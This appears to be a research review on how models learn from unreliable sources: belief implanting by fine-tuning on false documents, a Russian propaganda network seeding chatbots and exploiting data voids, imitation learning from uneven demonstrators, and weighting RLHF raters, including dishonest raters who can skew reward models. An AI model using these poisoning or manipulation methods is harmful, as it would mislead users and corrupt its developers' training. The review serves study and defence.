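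The most direct evidence on belief suggests that training on false documents can make a language model believe what they claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 computer-written documents that all supported one false claim, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it generally held to such claims when another model argued against them over several turns. Most claims took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

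The researchers then rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented, or missing. This made no difference to how firmly the model believed the claim. Clear statements that were consistent across documents mattered much more.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which following the better source helped the model predict other text. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every source made the same claim, so the model had no disagreement to learn from. But it presumably had plenty of chances during pretraining to learn that a famous university is more reliable than an unknown one, and it did not use that knowledge here.

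A claim's implausibility offered more protection. Training convinced the model less firmly of claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model would use the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training predicted fairly well whether it would come to believe the claim.

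Models are also less likely to abandon a claim learned in training than one given in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned a false belief under pressure if it came only from instructions in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) again found that beliefs set through a prompt were weaker than those learned by training on documents.

Models can rate the credibility of sources to some extent, but they don't always use those ratings when they answer questions. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which covered only eight news outlets, tested models that process both images and text. It reports that the credibility they assign to the outlets correlates with one organisation's ratings, with some misjudgements. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented subjects, labelled with sources that ranged from an encyclopedia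 to fan fiction. The models could all rank the sources correctly when asked. But when the only relevant document was fiction or an anonymous rant, most of them repeated its claims nearly every time, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the bad one, and those that reasoned at length before answering did best. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more careful. The pattern is still informative because a propagandist would look for subjects covered only by bad sources.

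### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The best-known attempt to influence AI systems through published text is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Its 150 domains published about 3.6 million articles in a year, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Because the sites are so awkward to read, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded in early 2025 that their main audience was software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

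In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers and debunked them in 48%. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the explanation. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site, usually with some kind of caution. All 34 answered very specific questions, either NewsGuard's or the researchers' own, and none answered the three questions about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked.

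They concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They also criticised NewsGuard for not releasing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones. Their own study was small, and most of its questions were narrow too.

Later results vary just as widely, largely because researchers ask about different things. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims by a single sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). A journalist at the German broadcaster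 NDR asked 30 questions, and the answers to two of them cited the Pravda network, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election and compared them by language. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These figures count citations, so they include answers that cited a source to reject it. Exposure did not rise as the election approached. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants search for and select pages.

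There is good evidence that people are trying to influence AI systems. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans by a sanctioned Russian contractor, which include imitation encyclopedias and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The plans show only intent, and contractors have reason to exaggerate their reach.

There is also good evidence that such text gets into chatbots' answers through web search. None of these audits shows that the text changed what a model learned in training, because they mostly tested chatbots that could search the web while answering. To find out, researchers would have to question the same models with search turned off, or train two models that differ only in whether their data included the propaganda sites.

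Grooming and data voids also overlap more than the dispute suggests, because a campaign can look for gaps and fill them. Suppose a network publishes 50 articles making the same false claim. The network supplies about 5% of the text if 1,000 other articles cover the subject accurately, but about 96% if only two do. The Lawfare website describes false stories spreading this way, through fringe outlets that repeat the same terms until AI systems pick them up.

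The two explanations suggest different remedies. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites for chatbots to exclude, much as TildeOpen's developers excluded such sites from training. The list would block known sites, but not the same claims on respectable-looking ones, a tactic Demos also documented. Alyukov and colleagues recommend warning users when a search finds few reliable sources, and supporting journalists and researchers who can cover neglected subjects. Two accurate articles would still be outnumbered by the network's 50, but they would give a model something to compare the 50 with, and models in Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests chose best when they could make such a comparison.

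## Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

Suppose a robotics company asks ten people to steer a robot arm by remote control, records what they do and trains a system on the recordings. Some of the ten will be deft and others clumsy, and the company may not know which are which. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from such recordings, treats every recorded action as correct. The system gives each possible action a in situation s a probability π(a | s), and training minimises the average of

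−log π(a | s)

over every step of every demonstration. Language models incur the same penalty in pretraining, and the result is again close to unbiased copying. If 60% of demonstrators went left at some point, the system learns to go left 60% of the time.

Suppose 60% of the demonstrations come from people who succeed 90% of the time, and 40% from people who succeed 40% of the time. A system that picked a demonstration at random and copied it perfectly would succeed 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the time, which is better than the weaker group but well below the stronger one.

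Real systems can do worse than this, because they choose one action at a time and may start on one person's plan and finish on another's. If half the demonstrators steer left around a post and half steer right, a system that predicts the average steering angle will hit the post. A system can also do better by always taking the most common action, which avoids the weaker group's mistakes as long as the skilled people are a majority and agree with one another.

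Discarding failed demonstrations helps less than it might seem to. In the example, 77% of the successful demonstrations come from the skilled group. If the weaker group's successes were mostly luck, a system that copied only successes would succeed about 79% of the time. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, imitation learning is generally not meant to produce a system that outperforms its demonstrators. Doing better requires another source of information.

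### How small errors grow

A system that clones perfect demonstrators still makes occasional mistakes, and a mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstrator was ever in. It has no examples of what to do there, so it is likely to make another mistake. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from its first error. On average, it spends about half a step off course in a 10-step task and about 37 steps off course in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many steps off course.

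Ross and Bagnell published the classic bound in 2010. If the system disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, a task has H steps and each step is worth at most one point, the system can fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to

εH².

One factor of H arises because a longer task has more steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other because each mistake can spoil more of the later steps.

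A method called DAgger reduces the problem by letting the system act during training and asking the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The shortfall is then proportional to μεH, where μ is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, μ is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task. However, the method requires an expert who is available to answer questions during training.

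Later work suggests that the classic bound is often too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the logarithmic penalty given above. The sum of this penalty over a demonstration equals −log of the probability that the system would reproduce the whole demonstration, so training on it discourages errors over the entire task. They showed that the shortfall grows only in proportion to H if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the system uses one rule throughout the task and can represent the expert's rule. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range regardless of the task's length, the shortfall need not grow with H at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

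A pool of people who act differently looks to the learner like one expert who acts at random. For such experts, Foster and colleagues found that the dependence on H² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Mixed demonstrations can therefore do harm both by including bad actions and by making long tasks harder to learn.

Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A learner can predict a word exactly but can only approximate the right steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances naturally die away. Their construction has two possible versions of the machine, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell them apart. The corrections that steady one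 version destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a case, applying no control eventually worked better than any of the imitators.

This result applies to systems that respond smoothly and predictably to their current situation. Committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or using demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data show how the expert recovers. It finds that this removes the need to consult the expert during training.

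A developer who keeps only flawless demonstrations may therefore remove the most useful ones. A recording of someone nearly dropping a cup and then catching it contains a mistake, but it also shows how to recover from one.

### Finding the better demonstrations

Developers have several ways to improve on a mixed pool, and each requires information that behaviour cloning does without.

| Method | What it needs | Sign that it has failed |
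|---|---|---|
| Weight demonstrations by quality | Quality ratings, or a way to estimate them | The system does worse than one trained without weights |
| Infer each demonstrator's skill | A record of who did what, and at least one action checked by an expert | Everyone seems equally skilled, or good and bad actions swap places |
| Rank demonstrations and extrapolate | A ranking, and practice in the environment | The predicted score rises while real performance falls |
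| Select data by its effect | Results of test runs | New test runs produce a different ranking |
| Learn from reward as well | A reward for real success, and practice in the environment | Repeated training runs give very different results |

Weighting changes how much each demonstration counts. In the earlier example, counting skilled people's demonstrations three times raises their share from 60% to 82%, and a perfect copier's success rate from 70% to 81%. Counting the less skilled people's demonstrations three times instead would lower the success rate to 57%. In some methods, people provide the information for setting weights by rating their confidence in individual demonstrations or by comparing pairs of them.

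Other methods estimate the weights automatically. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), one network learns to distinguish the system's behaviour from the demonstrators', while the system learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. A weighted version, WGAIL, uses that network's outputs to give more weight to demonstrations it estimates are better. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, compared the two on a simulated four-legged robot. When half of the demonstrated actions were good, WGAIL scored 1,744 and GAIL 1,387. When only a tenth were good, WGAIL scored 972 and GAIL 1,440. The weights depend on a network that may be unreliable early in training. In this test, weighting lowered the score when the data were worst, although WGAIL's scores varied a lot.

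Pan and colleagues proposed LEOS-IL, a method that infers each demonstrator's skill. It starts by training a network to guess which demonstrator performed each action. Suppose one demonstrator acts well 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both provide the same amount of data. A good action then has a 90% chance of coming from the first demonstrator, and a bad one has a 90% chance of coming from the second. Learning to tell the demonstrators apart therefore helps the network tell good actions from bad ones.

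The algorithm starts with random guesses about each demonstrator's skill and uses them to score each action. It then re-estimates each demonstrator's skill as the share of their actions that scored above 0.5, and repeats both steps. The system then practises in a simulator, using the scores as its reward, while the algorithm keeps refining them.

Sometimes the skill estimates converge on nearly the same value, and the algorithm has to start again from new guesses. It can also mistake the worse actions for the better ones, because the data show that there are two kinds of action but not which kind is better. The researchers resolved this by asking an expert to check five actions, and found that checking one worked about as well.

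On the four-legged robot, with demonstrators who acted well between 10% and 90% of the time, LEOS-IL scored 6,085, compared with 1,342 for behaviour cloning and 1,428 for ILEED, an earlier method that also infers skill. GAIL scored 5,660 when the researchers gave it only the good actions. With demonstrators who acted well 5% to 15% of the time, LEOS-IL still scored 5,932. In this harder test, between 43% and 79% of the actions it initially labelled good were in fact good, depending on the task. Refining the scores during practice raised this to at least 88%.

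A learner can sometimes do well even when most of what it sees is wrong, which it could never do by following the majority. For this, it needs demonstrators who differ in skill and a little trustworthy evidence about which of them are better.

The test favoured LEOS-IL, though. All six demonstrators were computer-generated mixtures of the same good policy and the same poor one, so they differed only in how often they acted well. Real people also differ in style, which a network might mistake for skill. The researchers also set the share of actions to treat as good to the true share, which a developer would not normally know. LEOS-IL could practise in the simulator, while behaviour cloning and ILEED could not. Inferring skill from patterns in the data is also useful for people who rate outputs.

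### Going beyond the best demonstrator

A ranking of demonstrations can show what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, even if none of them fully achieved it. Suppose three drivers complete a lap in 100, 90 and 80 seconds, and the faster ones brake later. A system that learns to predict the ranking may rate even later braking higher, and can then practise until it beats all three drivers.

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced in 2020, produces the ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrators, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. It then learns a reward function that gives higher totals to better-ranked behaviour, and trains a new system to maximise that reward. The danger is extrapolating too far. For example, a car that brakes later and later eventually leaves the track. The learned reward may keep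 rising even then, so the developer needs a separate measure of real performance.

Another approach is to measure what each demonstration does to the trained system. In *CUPID* (2025), Agia, Sinha and colleagues estimate how much the system's success rate would change if a given demonstration counted slightly more in training. Retraining the system once for every demonstration would take too long, so they use influence functions, which approximate the change from the trained system's gradients.

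The procedure starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The developer runs the trained system several times and scores each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in those runs, the influence function estimates how much each demonstration made that action more likely. A demonstration's score rises if it encouraged actions in successful runs and falls if it encouraged actions in failed ones. The developer can then remove the lowest-ranked demonstrations, or use the same scoring method to choose among new ones.

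Agia and colleagues considered only successful demonstrations, so discarding failures would have removed nothing. Yet less than 33% of the data, chosen with their method, was enough to train systems that matched the state of the art on RoboMimic, a set of simulated robot tasks. Intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing at random, so a smooth, confident demonstration isn't necessarily one that the system can learn from.

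*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that the scores can be very noisy when there are few test runs. A developer can check for this by calculating the scores from two separate sets of runs and comparing the rankings. The scores also reflect only what happens in the tests, so a demonstration that planted a backdoor might look harmless if the trigger never appeared in them.

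*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions, but measures how much each recorded action helps the system predict a separate set of demonstrations. It scores each action by the single case where it helps most, rather than by its average over all cases. The method needs no test runs, but the separate set has to be good. If the demonstrators in that set share a bad habit, the method will favour demonstrations with the same habit.

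When the environment provides a reward, the learner can judge the demonstrator's actions for itself. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm called DIIQN that does this using only the sequence of situations an expert went through. It works out which actions the expert probably took by looking for similar changes in its own experience. It then minimises

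ΦL_expert + (1 − Φ)L_own,

where L_expert and L_own are its errors in predicting future reward after the expert's actions and after its own. The weight Φ rises when the expert's action looks more valuable than the learner's. It stays low while the learner has had too little practice to judge, or is unsure what the expert did.

In four of five simplified Atari games, DIIQN earned 24% to 130% more than a standard algorithm that learned from reward alone. The fifth game was easy enough that the expert made no difference. In Space Invaders, DIIQN scored 186 by learning from experts who scored 95. Three methods that only imitated did not surpass the experts in any of the three games where the researchers tried them.

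The algorithm's reliance on the experts rose over the first 1.5 million training steps, levelled off for another million and fell almost to zero by the end, at 5 million. This resembles critical social learning, in which learners copy first and then improve on what they copied. When the algorithm relied on its own evaluations of the experts too early, its final scores varied much more between training runs.

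An extended version of DIIQN can learn from experts who can do things the learner can't. If the learner can't copy a move, it searches its own experience for another route that rejoins the expert's path later. In a maze where the expert and the learner had different moves available, this version found the best route in 43,000 steps, compared with 90,000 for ordinary DIIQN and 121,000 without an expert.

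Learning from reward is the most direct way to surpass the demonstrators, but it requires a reward that captures what the developer wants and a setting where the learner can fail safely. Developers often use demonstrations because they have neither.

### When watching an expert helps

Even a learner with its own source of reward has limited time, so it has to decide how much attention to give an expert. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. The learner uses a method called Thompson sampling. It has a list of possible worlds, each with its own payoffs and a probability of being the real one. In every round it picks a world at random according to these probabilities, takes the action that would be best in that world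 and updates the probabilities.

The expert knows the true world and always takes the best action. The learner sees what the expert wins, but not which machine the expert played. Regret is the difference between what the learner earns and what the best action would have earned. If the learner studies a set of expert outcomes D before it starts, its expected regret over T rounds is at most

C√(T(H(A\*) − I(A\*; D))).

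C is a constant that depends on the problem. H(A\*) is the learner's initial uncertainty about which action is best, and I(A\*; D) is how much the expert's outcomes reduce that uncertainty on average. If eight actions are equally likely to be best, the initial uncertainty is three bits. Expert data that supply two of those bits lower the bound by 42%, and data that supply all three lower it to zero.

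Watching an expert doesn't always help. If the best machine pays out in the same pattern in every possible world, a learner can't tell from the expert's wins which machine to play. A few observations may be enough to identify the world if the best machine's pattern is different in each one.

In a second version of the problem, the learner can observe either its own result or the expert's in each round, but not both. Under the researchers' rule, it estimates how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty about the best action and uses the more informative one. Where expert outcomes were useless, learners with this rule consistently relied on their own results. Where outcomes differed somewhat between worlds, the rule reduced regret by 12% and 8% after 2,000 rounds, compared with learners that always used the same source. Where the true world's best action had an unmistakable outcome, regret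 after 500 rounds was 99% lower than with ordinary Thompson sampling.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues then tested what happens when the learner completely trusts an expert who takes the best action only some of the time and otherwise chooses at random among the rest. Studying this expert's outcomes in advance did not help the learner in the worst case. When the expert was right more often, the learner still found the best action eventually, but much more slowly than with a perfect expert.

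An adversarial expert mixed genuine outcomes with outcomes from a different world, which it chose so that a learner that believed that world was the real one would pick the worst action. When genuine outcomes were rare, the learner did worse than it would have without an expert. Unlike random mistakes, the adversary's false outcomes all supported the same wrong conclusion.

More data can make this worse. Suppose the expert's wins are red 80% of the time in the true world and 20% of the time in the false one. If only 40% of the outcomes are genuine, the learner sees red 44% of the time, which fits the false world better. After 1,000 observations, it will almost certainly be convinced that the false world is real. If more than half the outcomes were genuine, it would eventually reach the right answer.

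A merely mistaken expert can also harm a learner if watching the expert replaces learning from experience. In another experiment, the expert acted at random half the time, and the learner could use only one observation per round. Where expert outcomes seemed informative, a learner that assumed the expert was perfect continued to have high regret. A learner that also estimated how the expert behaved detected the problem and switched to learning from its own results.

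That defence assumes that the expert can choose which machines to play but cannot invent outcomes, and that the expert's behaviour doesn't change over time. The adversary in the earlier test broke the first assumption by showing outcomes from another world. The researchers tested the defence only against an expert who made random mistakes, so it may not work against one who deceives deliberately.

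### Imitators with opponents

An imitator can also be vulnerable when its demonstrators are honest and highly skilled. Two chess experts may never try a certain early attack because both know the defence that beats it, so recordings of their games won't show that defence. A system could learn to reproduce every recorded move and still lose to an opponent who plays that attack.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies this problem in games where the experts play a Nash equilibrium, so no player could gain by changing strategy alone. It measures an imitator's weakness by its Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep to the strategies the imitator learned. Perfect imitation guarantees a gap of zero if the demonstrations cover every possible situation. If some situations are missing, the gap can grow in proportion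 to the length of the game, even when the imitator matches the experts exactly in all the others.

An imitator can also do worse than the experts if it encounters every situation exactly as often as they do but takes different actions. In a cooperative game that the researchers constructed, the experts gain an average of two thirds of a point per round, while such an imitator loses one point per round.

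A developer also can't easily work out how vulnerable an imitator is from how closely it matches the experts. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given imitation error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium from scratch, even for someone who knows all the rules and payoffs.

There is a useful guarantee when each expert's strategy is best whatever the other players do. With n players, the Nash gap is then at most

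2nε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how far the imitator's action probabilities differ from the experts' and γ is how much each round counts relative to the one before. With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4, when the worst possible gap is 20. In other games, the bound has an extra term for how much a player's best strategy changes when the others play slightly differently. In chess or poker, a small change by one player can completely change the other's best reply, so close imitation guarantees very little.

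Much as with compounding errors, the problem arises because the system ends up in situations its demonstrators never showed it. A robot drifts into them by accident, but an opponent can steer the system there on purpose, so a situation that almost never arises in normal play can become the one it faces most often. Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding some imperfect play to the demonstrations. In the chess example, somebody would have to try the attack so that the experts could show how to beat it.

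## Weighing human feedback from many raters

People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't write a sonnet may still be able to tell which of two is better, so a system that learns from ratings can surpass both its demonstrators and its raters. But a developer needs many ratings, and some raters will be careless, mistaken or dishonest.

### How ratings become a reward model

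To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. It follows that r_A − r_B is the log-odds of a rater choosing A. If 80% of raters choose A, the odds are 4 to 1 and A's reward is log 4, or 1.39, higher than B's. The developer trains the reward model to give high probability to the choices raters actually made. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

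The formula does not depend on who the rater was. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that almost all deployed systems treat their ratings as if one person gave them all, although several developers found that their raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

Suppose honest raters prefer the better answer 80% of the time, but a fifth of all raters vote in reverse, perhaps because they misread the instructions. The better answer then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the votes, and its advantage in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.75. It still scores higher, but other parts of the reward can more easily outweigh the smaller gap. Raters who guess at random do less damage. If a fifth of raters guess, the better answer gets 74% of the votes, and even if nine in ten guess, it gets 53%.

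Reversed raters are most dangerous when they concentrate on one topic. If they supply 60% of the ratings on that topic, the better answer gets only 44% of the votes. Its advantage becomes −0.24, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. A developer who looks only at overall agreement would hardly notice, because if the topic accounts for 1% of all ratings and everyone else is honest, overall agreement falls only from 80% to 79.6%.

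### Working out who is reliable

A developer who knew the right answers could simply grade the raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without them. Their example was patient records, where observers disagree and nobody knows the true answer. Applied to ratings, the method works as follows:

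1. Guess the right answer to each comparison, for example by taking the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how often each rater picks each option when a given option is right.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first rater chooses A and the others choose B. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being right, even though two of the three raters chose B.

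When raters make mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

log(p / (1 − p)),

as Berend and Kontorovich explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and five of them together have 2.03, so the better rater should prevail even if all five disagree. It would be a close call, since the better rater would then have only a 54% chance of being right, and a sixth dissenter would reverse the decision. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, and is as informative as the best rater once the developer knows to reverse their votes.

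Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's approach to two public collections of ratings. In one, 227 people rated 10,461 pairs of answers. The average estimated reliability was 0.65, where guessing among the three options (A, B or a tie) would give 0.33. The method classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and the researchers left ties out of the training data. They also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. When their scaling setting is 1, a unanimous vote counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters.

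Adding this to DPO raised one model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model on a set of hard questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. With the extra weight for agreement but without the reliability estimates, the rate was 42.5%, so most of the benefit came from the estimates. A second model's win rate on the same questions fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. With a different training method and the other collection of ratings, better weighting raised the first model's win rate on a general benchmark from 12% to 26%, but the rate had been 32% before any of this training, so the model was still better off without those ratings.

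A single reliability score for each rater leaves out useful information, because raters may be good at recognising one kind of answer and bad at another. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation in which raters' errors depended on the true category. With three raters per item, majority voting and weighting each rater by overall reliability both recovered 79.4% of the labels. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% because it estimates a separate error rate for each category.

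Any estimate of a rater's reliability needs enough ratings from that person. Huang and colleagues found that most of the raters with very low scores had simply rated too few pairs. Luck can also make poor raters look good. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting at least four out of five test questions right.

### When the majority is wrong

Dawid and Skene's method can make matters worse if most raters share a misconception. Suppose six out of ten raters believe the same medical myth. The method first treats their answer as correct, then scores the six as reliable and the four who know better as unreliable, and each later round strengthens the mistake.

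Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind their weights. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what happens without it, using AI models as the raters. Nine models from seven families, all from 2025 or earlier, judged whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated the number of independent votes as

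k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same ability, and hardly better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

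Weighting the judges by accuracy or with Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that methods which assume independence can remain inferior no matter how many judges the developer adds, because they count repeated errors as new evidence. It recommends estimating how judges' errors depend on one another and discounting their agreement accordingly.

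People learn from the same teachers and read the same websites, so a developer can't assume that human raters are independent. A small set of questions whose answers an outside expert has checked can expose errors the raters share, but only on the topics those questions cover. Pan and colleagues' algorithm similarly used a few expert checks to identify which demonstrated actions were good.

### Raters who want different things

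A rater who likes blunt answers is no less accurate than one who likes tactful ones. But if 70% of raters consistently prefer bluntness and the rest consistently prefer tact, Dawid and Skene's method will estimate that the minority is nearly always wrong and give them negative weights, so their votes for tact count as evidence for bluntness.

Whether a developer should weight raters by reliability depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about what is true or good, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. In the first role, a rater who disagrees with the designers is making a mistake. Weighting by reliability suits the second role, but in the third, a developer who gives minority views less weight takes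 away some of those raters' authority to decide.

Asking the same person again can help separate carelessness from real differences in preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests checking whether raters give the same answer at a later date, with different wording and with the options in a different order. Raters who contradict themselves add noise, but if two raters disagree and each is consistent, they probably want different things. The paper proposes giving inconsistent raters less weight, which doesn't penalise anyone for holding an unusual view.

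Developers who ignore these differences still resolve them implicitly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard method implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, an answer's Borda score is the average share of votes it wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the votes against both B and C, so it scores 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it scores 70% and ranks first, even though most raters prefer A.

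| Answer | Score if everyone is honest | Score if A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

With honest ratings, B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to both alternatives. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But A's supporters can make A win by lying in their ratings of the other two answers.

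### Choosing whom to ask

If some raters are better than others, a developer can also choose which ones to ask. Freedman and colleagues studied this choice with a system that recommends academic conferences to a student. The system isn't told which types of paper are relevant, but it can have three professors compare them. In each of 1,000 rounds, it either recommends a conference or queries one of the professors, so each query uses up a chance to make a recommendation.

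Their method, active teacher selection, keeps a probability for every possible set of relevance scores. It simulates the possible results of each available move and picks the move with the highest expected long-run benefit. Over 20 versions of the problem, it earned more than methods that gathered ratings for a fixed period and then stopped. Those methods always asked the middle professor, so they may have done worse partly because they used a poor source. But when the researchers let active teacher selection decide only when to ask, and chose the professor at random themselves, it typically failed to find the best conference.

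The most accurate rater isn't always the most informative. Freedman and colleagues multiply each reward in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β, which is higher for more accurate raters. Suppose professors compare two types of paper, and one type is worth either 1 or 3 points more than the other. A professor with β = 50 will prefer the better type almost every time either way, so we can learn the order from the answers but not the size of the difference. A professor with β = 0.3 will prefer it 57% of the time if the difference is 1 and 71% if it is 3, so with enough answers we can tell which is true. With too much noise, the size becomes hard to detect again, since at β = 0.01 the figures would be 50.2% and 50.7%.

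In a second test, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of varying accuracy and price, and the system had to find the best of several vaccines. A strategy that never ran any tests earned slightly more on average because it saved the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine worked best. The framework assumes that all teachers want the same thing, so it can't resolve disputes between people with different values.

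Developers who collect ratings from the public have much less control over who the raters are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with anonymous users, who have no contract and won't take a test. It filters and weights their ratings using known differences in quality between the models that wrote the answers. A user who often prefers the weaker model's answers is probably not paying attention, though they may have noticed a fault in the stronger model that the developer missed.

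### Raters with an agenda

A rater who wants to change the system's behaviour has an advantage over a careless one, because he can choose which ratings to falsify. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, not even the rater, cares about, which gives him far more influence over everything else.

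Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that if no rater can ever gain by lying, a method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. The result follows from a classic voting theorem that any rule immune to lying must either let one fixed voter decide or only ever choose between two fixed options.

One proposed compromise uses medians. Suppose five raters' true weights on brevity are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and one of the raters whose true weight is 3 claims 100. The average jumps from 2.2 to 21.6, but the median stays at 2. The method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. Under certain assumptions, including that the ratings cover enough different cases, raters gain little by lying. The possible gain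 shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so four times as many ratings halve it. The drawback is that a median also ignores honest raters who feel very strongly.

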